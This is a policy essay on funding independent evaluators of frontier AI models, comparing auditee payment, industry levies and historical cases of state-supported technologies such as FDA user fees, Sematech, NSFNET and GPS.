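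AVERI, a non-profit that studies and carries out audits, has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits from six AI and cloud companies, including Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports his statement that AVERI took no compensation for an audit of DeepMind.

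Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in established industries, and it generally asks clients to pay the market price. It turns down work if the fee depends on the result, and won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a client can't work on that client's evaluation. This model could become self-sustaining on fees alone, but Apollo would still want another contract from the companies it evaluates.

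The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed conditions, which also cover pay that depends on results, leave the same problem. They could still help if most evaluators insisted on them. Speakers at the forum's launch came from METR, AVERI, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, and a developer that wanted looser terms than these organisations would accept would have to look elsewhere. General consultancies might well accept looser terms, so voluntary rules would work better if laws or buyers did not recognise evaluations that broke them.

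METR has shown that an evaluator can rely on a developer for access and still publish criticism. In a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, it objected to the small sample and the framing of a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is encouraging, but METR is the best-known evaluator and takes no fees. A small firm that relied on Anthropic for half its income might have written a gentler review.

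METR has also found a way to make redactions less harmful. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In the summary, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says otherwise, so readers know whether METR thought the missing material mattered even though they can't see it.

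### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A harsh report could therefore put Accenture's wider business with Anthropic at risk, not just the evaluation fee. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic was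 also discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. An existing contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

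The talks also covered a rule against an embedded firm working inside two developers at once. The rule would protect trade secrets, but it could make the firm completely dependent on one client.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced better terms for METR on 15 October, under which METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

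Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship. That is reasonable, but the arrangement gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic will decide after the first review whether to expand SecureBio's access and publication rights.

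In October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it had just dismissed three employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and accused all three of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, and the right to publish findings does not make up for that missing information.

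Outside work at both companies has nevertheless continued. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. By 5 November METR had also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

### Huawei's money and Britain's oversight board

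A company can pay to be examined without controlling the result. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security weaknesses in the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances.

After a parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement in 2013, the government gave the intelligence agency GCHQ a leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff, and in 2014 it set up an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, whose members came from government, phone companies and Huawei. Each year outside auditors checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

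Huawei went on paying for the centre even as the reports became more critical. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it described serious and systematic defects in the company's software engineering and said Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems.

Huawei had a strong reason to put up with this, because the government could shut it out of a valuable market. Ministers did ban it from Britain's 5G networks in 2020, mainly because new American sanctions affected its supply of chips. British phone companies could buy from Ericsson or Nokia instead. A government that wants its hospitals and ministries to use the best AI models has fewer alternatives, so its threat to exclude a leading developer would be less believable.

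For years the centre's engineers could read Huawei's source code but could not confirm that the same code was running in British networks. AI evaluators face a similar problem if the model they test differs from the one the company releases.

Even so, a government could divide control as Britain did. A developer could pay for its evaluator, while a public body appointed the evaluator's director and decided what to publish. The government would pay only the salaries of a few capable overseers, far less than the cost of the evaluation itself.

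### Is auditee payment defensible?

One argument for charging audited companies is that funding grows with the industry. Each new frontier developer would pay its own fee, whereas an institute on a fixed grant would have to divide its staff among more companies. But auditors can file more reports without doing more checking. Gujarat's auditors filed many reports but charged too little to pay for the measurements. A minimum fee would help only if someone also checked the auditors' work.

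Fairness is also a good reason to make developers pay, since they create the risk being examined. But they can pay without choosing the examiner. Huawei paid for its centre, and GCHQ helped choose the people who ran it.

The strongest part of the defence is that auditors have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to matter more in a market with only a few auditors. METR cares about its reputation for honesty, but it needs to impress its donors and the public, while an evaluator that depends on fees also needs to impress its clients, who may prefer leniency. The rating agencies had spent decades building their reputations and still gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities.

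Reputation also works only if people eventually find out who was wrong. When a company goes bankrupt, investors learn that its auditor missed something, but a lenient evaluation of catastrophic risk might go unnoticed for years.

Financial auditing works tolerably well most of the time even though companies pay their own auditors, but auditors of American public companies also face lawsuits and inspections by an oversight board that Congress created in 2002. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If only two firms could audit frontier developers, such a body would hesitate to use that power, because shutting down one would leave the other with no competitor and twice the work.

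## Levies and statutory fees on the industry

A levy makes a whole industry pay to be examined, as Huawei paid for its own examination, and no company can choose its examiner. If the law is well written, the examiners also don't need a new grant each year.

A levy helps an evaluator because the law reserves the money for oversight, whereas revenue from a tax on AI normally goes into the general budget. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options such as a tax on AI companies' revenue and a token tax, which would charge for the small units of text that models process. A government could raise billions from such taxes without helping an evaluator, which would still have to ask for a share of the budget.

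### Four working systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In fiscal 2026, the fees were about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data and about $442,000 a year for each eligible product already on sale. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. The budget was about $944 million in fiscal 2025, and fees covered more than four-fifths of it. The NRC bills for its staff's time, at $318 an hour that year, and charges more than $5 million a year for each operating power reactor.

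The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Its 2026 budget is about $362 million. Public companies pay most of it, in proportion to their market value, and securities brokers and dealers pay the rest.

Very large online platforms and search engines pay the European Commission's costs of supervising them under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission divides these costs among them by number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is about 0.03% of the $39 billion profit it made in 2023.

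| | Drug fees | Nuclear fees | PCAOB fee | EU platform fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Applications and products | Staff hours and licences | Market value, or capital for brokers | Users, with a ceiling based on profit |
| Who sets the total | Congress, after talks between the FDA and industry | Congress, through the NRC's budget | The PCAOB, with approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | European Commission |
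| Yearly appropriation needed to spend it | Yes | Yes | No | No, EU rules earmark it |
| Expiry date | September 2027 | None | None | None |

### Who pays, and on what base

A regulator can charge someone other than the body it inspects. The PCAOB inspects audit firms but charges their clients, so an audit firm can't threaten to withhold funding. A regulator of AI evaluators could charge developers in the same way. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes funding evaluation itself by charging frontier developers first and adding companies that use AI later.

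The base of a levy determines how companies share the bill. Suppose ten developers must fund a budget of $80 million. A flat charge would be $8 million each, which is negligible for a company with $80 billion in revenue but might be a burden for one with $600 million. A charge on revenue avoids this problem but is harder to apply to companies that also have other businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If the levy applied to all of it, Alphabet would pay far more than OpenAI for oversight of similar models. If the levy applied only to AI revenue, Alphabet would have to decide how much of its income from search advertisements came from AI.

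Profit is a worse base for an AI levy. Meta and TikTok complained that the EU's method burdened profitable companies while exempting loss-making platforms with many users, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). A frontier developer can lose money for years, so if its fee were capped based on profit, it might pay nothing when its models most need testing.

Hourly billing, which the NRC uses, charges the most to the companies that create the most work. But it gives the examiner a reason to take longer, and the company a reason to withhold anything that might prompt more questions.

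A levy can also be open to legal challenge if its base is poorly specified. Meta and TikTok challenged the EU fee, and on 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set their 2023 bills. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025), the Commission had set out its method of counting users in those individual decisions. Because the method was an essential part of the fee, it should have been in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block.

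The companies won very little money. The court found no error in their obligation to pay and kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the procedure. If neither side appealed within the two months and ten days allowed, the Commission's deadline is late November 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the Commission could add the method to its existing regulation on fees instead of writing a new one. But Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, point out that the court didn't decide whether the Commission's use of outside data to count users was fair, so the companies could raise that complaint again.

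An AI levy would probably face similar lawsuits, even if the charges were small. Putting the levy formula in the law itself would remove one ground for suing.

### Who controls the money

An evaluator that sets its own levy can pass the cost of its inefficiencies on to the industry, but companies could underfund it if they set the rate. The arrangement for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a reasonable compromise, because the board proposes a budget and the SEC approves it. The law also sends the fines the PCAOB collects to scholarships for accounting students, so the board can't balance its budget by fining more firms.

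An agency can recover its full cost through a levy and still depend on yearly appropriations. The NRC's fees go to the Treasury, and Congress still votes on the agency's budget each year. The FDA can't collect drug fees until an appropriations act authorises them. When the US government shut down in October 2025, the FDA kept reviewing drugs with fees left over from earlier years but couldn't accept new applications that required a fee. The PCAOB was unaffected because it holds its own money and doesn't need Congress to release it.

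Legislatures can also divert fees to other uses. Between the early 1990s and 2011, Congress repeatedly authorized the US patent office to spend less than it collected in fees from applicants. The difference, commonly estimated at around $1 billion, paid for unrelated parts of government. The safest arrangement for an AI evaluator would be a separate fund that it can draw on without a legislative vote, with a public audit each year.

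Another weakness of the drug fees is that they expire every five years. The deadline forces Congress to review how well the system works, but if Congress missed it, the FDA would have to dismiss many of its reviewers. The agency therefore badly needs an agreement with the industry before the law lapses.

None of this protects a regulator's leaders from removal. In 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, and the chair of the PCAOB resigned at the SEC's request. The same year the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is about 9% smaller than its 2025 budget. The PCAOB passes the money test because it needs no yearly grant, but a levy alone is not enough to pass the independence test.

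### What the drug industry's fees bought

Drug reviews became much faster after 1992. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fees paid for more reviewers, and in return, the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. It now aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months.

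A company owes the same application fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, so it can't buy an approval. The industry has influence because it helps set the goals. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with drug companies' representatives over deadlines, meetings and the use of the new money. The officials also consult patients and other groups, and Congress has to pass the law, but the package Congress receives is one the FDA and the industry have already agreed on.

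Those agreements can shape what an agency neglects. For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't use the fees to monitor the safety of drugs after approval. Congress allowed some of this spending in 2002 and, in 2007, removed the remaining limits on how long after approval it could continue. The fees had therefore strengthened drug review, which companies wanted to speed up, much more than safety monitoring, which might lead to their products being taken off the market.

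*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. In the original analysis, drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and about four times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter and colleagues corrected some errors but stood by their main conclusion.

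The size of the effect is uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. Difficult cases may also take reviewers until the deadline, and those drugs would have been riskier anyway. But the finding is consistent with officials sometimes asking too few questions because they have a deadline.

Comparisons of drugs approved before and after 1992 are less informative. Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) estimated that about 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the act received a new black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons within 16 years, compared with 21 of every 100 approved before it. Better monitoring or different kinds of drugs could explain some of the increase.

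The benefits of faster reviews may still have outweighed the harms. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. But these figures don't transfer easily to AI. If an evaluator misses a catastrophic risk, the harm could be far greater than that from one bad drug, and withdrawing a model won't help much if someone has already stolen or published its weights.

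Suppose an AI evaluator tests 20 models a year and agrees with developers to finish 90% of its evaluations within 21 days. It can miss the deadline for only two models a year, so it can run human uplift trials, which take eight weeks, on at most two. The other 18 will go without a trial, even though nobody has paid for a favourable result or told the evaluator to ignore biological risks.

Levy-funded evaluators should have deadlines, because a developer can reasonably object to waiting indefinitely. A public body should set the deadlines after an open consultation, and evaluators should be able to pause them if they find something alarming or the developer is slow to provide access. The same body could re-check a sample of evaluations and publish how often the evaluators missed something, so that evaluators aren't judged only on speed.

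### What an AI levy would cost

DSIT plans to give AISI £60 million a year, or about $80 million. In August 2026 The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion, and Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's at over $65 billion. Together that is more than $105 billion. If C is the budget that a levy has to raise and B is the revenue it applies to, the rate is

r = C / B = $80 million / $105 billion ≈ 0.08%

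OpenAI would pay about $30 million and Anthropic about $50 million. A budget five times as large, $400 million, would raise the rate to 0.38%. Adding Google, Meta and other developers would lower the rate.

These revenue figures are unaudited, and they are annualised, usually by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12. A levy would more likely use audited revenue from the previous year, which can be much lower for a fast-growing company. The table shows what the rate would be if that revenue were a quarter of the reported figure, and what it would be if a country could charge only for sales on its own territory and these made up 5% of the reported figure.

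| Yearly budget | All reported revenue ($105bn) | A quarter of it ($26bn) | 5% of it ($5bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80m | 0.08% | 0.30% | 1.5% |
| $400m | 0.38% | 1.5% | 7.6% |

The industry could easily afford a levy to fund an institute of AISI's size if the levy applied to worldwide revenue. It would become a serious cost if a single country wanted a much larger institute and could charge only for domestic sales. The levy would also need a reserve or a minimum charge in case revenue falls.

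### What governments and companies have proposed

New York has already passed a small AI levy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027 and applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. They have to share the full cost of administering the act, and can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying. The money will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, whose listed duties are to collect and review companies' reports, not to test models. The act requires developers to pay "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify the basis for calculating them, which seems to leave the levy open to a lawsuit after the EU ruling.

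The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The largest would have to hire a licensed private verification organisation to report on them at least every six months. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, this requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Each company would choose and pay its own verification organisation, so the fee would not fund the audits.

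Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a Politico report, describes a draft bill from Anthropic under which AI developers could pay the salaries of independent evaluators working under the Commerce Department. This could be a levy if the department set the charge and hired the evaluators, or a much weaker arrangement if each developer paid its own evaluators.

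The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a proposed ballot initiative that went further, creating a state commission that could certify evaluators, conduct audits and sometimes delay an expansion of a model's capabilities. Regulated companies would pay an annual charge of up to 0.5% of their California revenue, or in some cases a charge based on their research spending in the state, into a fund reserved for the commission. The state could also provide a start-up loan of up to $10 million. The office expected yearly costs in the tens of millions of dollars. If 5% of the $105 billion came from California, the maximum charge on revenue would raise about $26 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The fund would also receive fines of up to 20% of a company's California revenue, so unlike the PCAOB, the commission could gain financially from finding violations.

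In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms under the SEC. He wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by standards body* (2026). Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

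The Trump administration was considering a body like FINRA to vet top AI models, but Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that its funding was unclear. FINRA can rely on its fees because most firms that sell securities to the American public have to belong to it. Unless AI developers also have to join the new body, their payments would be voluntary, and they could stop paying after a critical report.

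Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed plan. A public body would approve the budget and fees of a compulsory fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, as the central pool in Gujarat did. The fee would depend partly on how much work a company's models are likely to create. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. Another part would support shared methods and new evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that could benefit from such a fund, but their plan addresses more of the weaknesses described above than the bills do.

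### Objections to a levy

A levy needs a law, which might take years to pass and could fail after lobbying, as New York's audit requirement did, while a grant can start within months. A FINRA-like body would probably need a law too. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to such organisations. But New York did pass its levy, and a levy, once passed, doesn't have to survive every budget as a grant does. A government would have to keep funding evaluators until the law passed, but the same law could also give them a right of access to models.

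Small developers worry that they will subsidise oversight designed for their largest competitors. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would address most of this concern, and a rate of 0.08% would cost a developer with $600 million in revenue less than $500,000. A levy can also favour newcomers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, charges applicants for advanced reactors less than half its normal hourly rate for some work. A small company may still build a dangerous model, but the evaluator could use money from larger companies to test it.

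Foreign companies are harder to charge, for political more than legal reasons. The EU bills Meta and TikTok through their European businesses, so a government can collect from a foreign company that wants to sell in its market. But in June 2025 Canada abandoned a tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Britain would take a similar risk with a levy that fell mainly on American developers. Britain could argue that a levy limited to the cost of testing is not a tax on American success, though the US government might not accept the distinction. Several countries could impose the same charge and share the test results, which would lower the rate and make retaliation against any one of them less likely.

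A levy on AI sales would largely miss a developer that gives away a model's weights, since it may earn little from the model. Counting the whole corporate group's revenue, as New York does, would reach a large company such as Meta but not a small foreign laboratory. Charging cloud companies that host open models would recover some of the money. More importantly, a levy can fund tests of models whose developers don't pay it. An evaluator that depends on fees has no customer for a test of a free foreign model, but one funded by a levy can run the test because the public needs to know the result.

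The companies that pay will also want a say in how the evaluator works, and the drug fees show that they can get one without paying for a particular result. Developers have useful knowledge about what a test costs and how long it takes, so excluding them completely would be a mistake. They can give evidence in public, like any other group, while someone else decides. Keeping the levy at its existing rate when talks break down would also help, because the evaluator could then refuse a bad agreement without losing its staff.

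## State-sponsored technologies that outgrew support and those that did not

A levy compels an industry to pay for its evaluators. Governments have sometimes avoided compulsion by supporting a technology until enough customers wanted to buy it. People who expect public money to start a lasting market for AI evaluation are hoping for something similar.

### How support can become unnecessary

A government first buys a product, or subsidises its buyers, at a price few private customers would pay. Manufacturers produce more and learn to make it more cheaply. As the price falls, some customers find the product worth buying for their own use, and their orders raise output further. The government reduces the subsidy, preferably on a schedule that manufacturers know in advance, and eventually stops paying.

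The usual model of the fall in cost comes from Theodore Wright, an engineer who studied aircraft production in 1936. In its standard form, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) uses, a product that costs c₀ when an industry has made z₀ units will cost c when the industry has made z units:

c = c₀ × (z / z₀)^(−α)

Each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−α), which economists call the learning rate. If α is about 0.32, the learning rate is 20%.

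Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 units of a device that now costs £100, and private customers will pay £41. With a 20% learning rate, the cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles, reaching £80 after 2,000 units, £64 after 4,000, £51 after 8,000 and £41 after 16,000. A government that pays the difference between the cost and £41 on the 15,000 extra units spends about £200,000 and can then stop. If the learning rate is only 10%, manufacturers have to make about 350,000 units before the cost reaches £41, and the government spends about £2.5 million.

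Early studies often found a learning rate of about 20%, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) describes those examples as almost certainly a biased sample. Some costs don't follow the curve at all. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts technologies with commodities such as coal, which can become more expensive no matter how much has been mined. It also notes that if output grows exponentially, cost can fall steadily with both output and time. A government may therefore credit its subsidy with savings that would have happened anyway.

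### Solar panels

Since 2000, German law has guaranteed owners of new solar panels a fixed price, called a feed-in tariff, for the electricity they supply to the grid. The guarantee lasts 20 years. The first tariff was about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for electricity. An owner who supplied 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year at that rate earned about €2,000 a year, or €40,000 over 20 years. For a long time, electricity customers covered the cost through a surcharge on their bills.

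The tariff for new panels fell by 5% a year from 2002, and later laws made the cuts larger when people installed more panels. Owners who already had panels kept their original rate, so the government could reduce its support without breaking a promise to them. cash.ch's *Aus für fixe Solardachförderung und Einschnitte für Windkraft in Deutschland* reports that a draft law of July 2026 started from a value of 6.2 cents for new rooftop systems, about an eighth of the first tariff.

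Other countries copied the German scheme, and global solar module prices fell by about 90% in the 2010s. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) still forecasts module costs with a version of Wright's law that researchers have studied across more than 50 technologies. Much of the manufacturing moved to China, so German customers helped pay for learning that benefited buyers and manufacturers elsewhere.

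Ending the support has been harder than reducing it. The July draft would have phased out fixed tariffs for new rooftop systems. By November, the governing parties had reportedly agreed to keep offering 20-year tariffs to new systems of up to 20 kilowatts for another five years (pv magazine, *Germany sets out solar tariff and grid connection reforms*, 2026). If that becomes law, the last payments will be due around 2051.

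German economy minister Katherina Reiche argues that small rooftop systems are already profitable without the tariff, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Small rooftop solar to keep guaranteed feed-in payments under tentative coalition deal* (2026). The solar lobby's own evidence partly supports her. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar lobby, industry and NGOs make last push to shape Germany’s renewables* (2026) reports that the lobby cited an estimate that a typical new system on a family home needs only 0.8 cents of support per kilowatt-hour. Solar has nearly outgrown its subsidy, but recipients will fight to keep even a small one.

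### Sematech

In 1987, 14 American chip companies founded Sematech, a research consortium, because Japanese manufacturers were producing better chips with less waste. The US government planned to contribute $100 million a year for five years, and the law limited public funding to half of the consortium's research costs. Members paid 1% of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

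Sematech's first five years of government support turned out to be too short, and the government extended it for four more. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that Sematech started slowly because its members wanted different things from it. As the first five years ended, GAO's *Federal Research* reported that the defence research agency DARPA planned to phase out its contribution, though the members wanted the funding to continue. Only half of the members said they were breaking even or seeing a return, according to Tech Monitor.

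In July 1994 Sematech's board voted to continue without federal money. The last $50 million came in fiscal 1996, by which time the government had paid $848 million and the members $863 million, according to Sematech's final report (1997). Moore said the decision surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own".

Sematech survived even as the cost of new chip factories kept rising, although the increase slowed from a doubling every 29 months to about 15% a year. Its members kept paying because they could share research that each would otherwise have had to do alone. The economist Kenneth Flamm told the National Research Council that their willingness to continue without a subsidy was the best test of whether they found Sematech worthwhile.

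That test doesn't show whether the public got good value. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* describes a study in which the economists Irwin and Klenow concluded that Sematech subsidised research that companies would have done anyway. They attributed the American industry's recovery more to a weaker dollar, trade agreements with Japan and the declining importance of memory chips. But Clark McFadden, who introduced the National Research Council's discussion, thought the companies would probably not have formed the consortium without the government. They may all be right, since a consortium can need public help to form and still spend some of its public money on work its members would have paid for.

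Sematech also changed when its public funding ended. Its early work improved manufacturing equipment that suppliers sold to members and non-members on equal terms. As it became private, Sematech said it had to concentrate on giving its members a competitive advantage, and it was no longer subject to federal audits. An AI evaluator could likewise survive by helping the developers that fund it and telling everyone else less.

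### The internet backbone

In the 1980s the US National Science Foundation (NSF) set up NSFNET, a network that gave researchers access to five supercomputers. Its backbone carried data over long distances between regional networks. The whole programme cost about $200 million between 1986 and 1995.

The NSF barred traffic unrelated to research and education from its backbone, so companies that wanted to send commercial data across the country needed private networks. Several firms built them. By the early 1990s, the government could buy much of the network service it was providing itself from private firms.

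*Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), by Merit, the non-profit that ran the backbone, describes the handover. The NSF published a draft plan for comment in 1992 and invited bids in May 1993. In early 1994 it chose three providers to run the exchange points where networks would pass data to one another. Merit kept the old backbone running for another year from May 1994 while the regional networks moved to commercial suppliers. The NSF gave those networks grants to buy connections and reduced the grants over several years.

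The NSF's old internet backbone closed on 30 April 1995. In *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet*, Kende (2025) credits commercial forces with the rapid growth that followed. The NSF, however, kept paying for a faster experimental network for researchers.

State AI institutes have done almost the opposite of what the NSF did with commercial traffic. If an institute tests a developer's models for free, the developer has less reason to pay a private evaluator for the same test. Early access to the models may justify free testing, but free testing makes it harder to hand the work over to private evaluators later.

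### GPS, a permanent subsidy

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites at a cost to taxpayers of more than $1 billion a year. Companies sell receivers, maps, delivery services and many other products and services that depend on the signals. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 that GPS had brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s.

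US law requires the government to provide the civilian GPS signal free of direct user fees. A fee would discourage some people from using the signal, even though serving them costs nothing extra. Receivers have become very cheap, but the satellites cost about the same no matter how many people use them.

A state AI institute's published methods and results resemble the GPS signal in that private firms can build paid services on them. Firms can use them to test a hospital's software or advise an insurer, and some could support themselves on fees. Their success would not make the institute self-sustaining, and it might even strengthen the case for a permanent grant, as GPS's private users have strengthened the case for publicly funding the satellites.

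### Synthetic fuels

In 1980, after the second sharp rise in oil prices in six years, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas substitutes from coal and shale. *The Death of Synfuels*, by the energy economist Hans Landsberg in *Resources*, describes a plan to spend $88 billion, with just under $20 billion available immediately. Congress wanted output equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992.

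Meeting the first target would have required ten plants, each producing 50,000 barrels a day, costing $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, and using untested technology, and nobody had built one yet. Landsberg thought Congress should have paid for research and learning first, instead of setting production targets.

Oil prices began to soften in mid-1982. Customers would buy synthetic fuel only if it cost no more than conventional fuel, so cheaper oil removed the demand and companies abandoned their projects. In 1984 Congress cut the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's spending authority by nearly half. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law abolishing the corporation from the following April, although the original law had ruled out closing it before September 1992.

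The losses were much smaller than the original budget, partly because many of the promises were price guarantees, which paid a company nothing until it produced fuel. The exception was the Great Plains plant in North Dakota. The Department of Energy had guaranteed $1.5 billion of loans for it, and ended up owning the plant when the companies behind it defaulted.

Demand for AI evaluation could also disappear for reasons evaluators can't control. Developers currently have political reasons to show that outsiders check their models. If a few years pass without a serious incident, or a new government stops asking for evaluations, developers that buy them mainly to reassure officials may stop.

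### A promise to buy vaccines

A sponsor can also pledge money to buy a product that is not yet ready, which is called an advance market commitment. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

An advance market commitment addresses a problem that economists call hold-up. Once a company has built a vaccine factory, it can't get its money back, so buyers can push the price down until it barely covers running costs. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. If donors commit to a price first, the company can invest with less risk.

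Under the pledge described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. A company that promised to supply a share of the 200 million doses needed each year got the same share of the $1.5 billion, as an extra payment on its first doses. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15%, which entitled each to $225 million. Kremer and colleagues argue that the money has to depend on capacity, because otherwise a single supplier could build a small factory and slowly collect the whole fund.

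By 2018 the pneumococcal vaccine reached nearly half of the target children in eligible countries. Coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine at the slower rate. But they helped to design the scheme, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Countries may have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine more than the rotavirus one.

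The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, and the Serum Institute of India, the first supplier from a developing country, did not get a contract until 2020.

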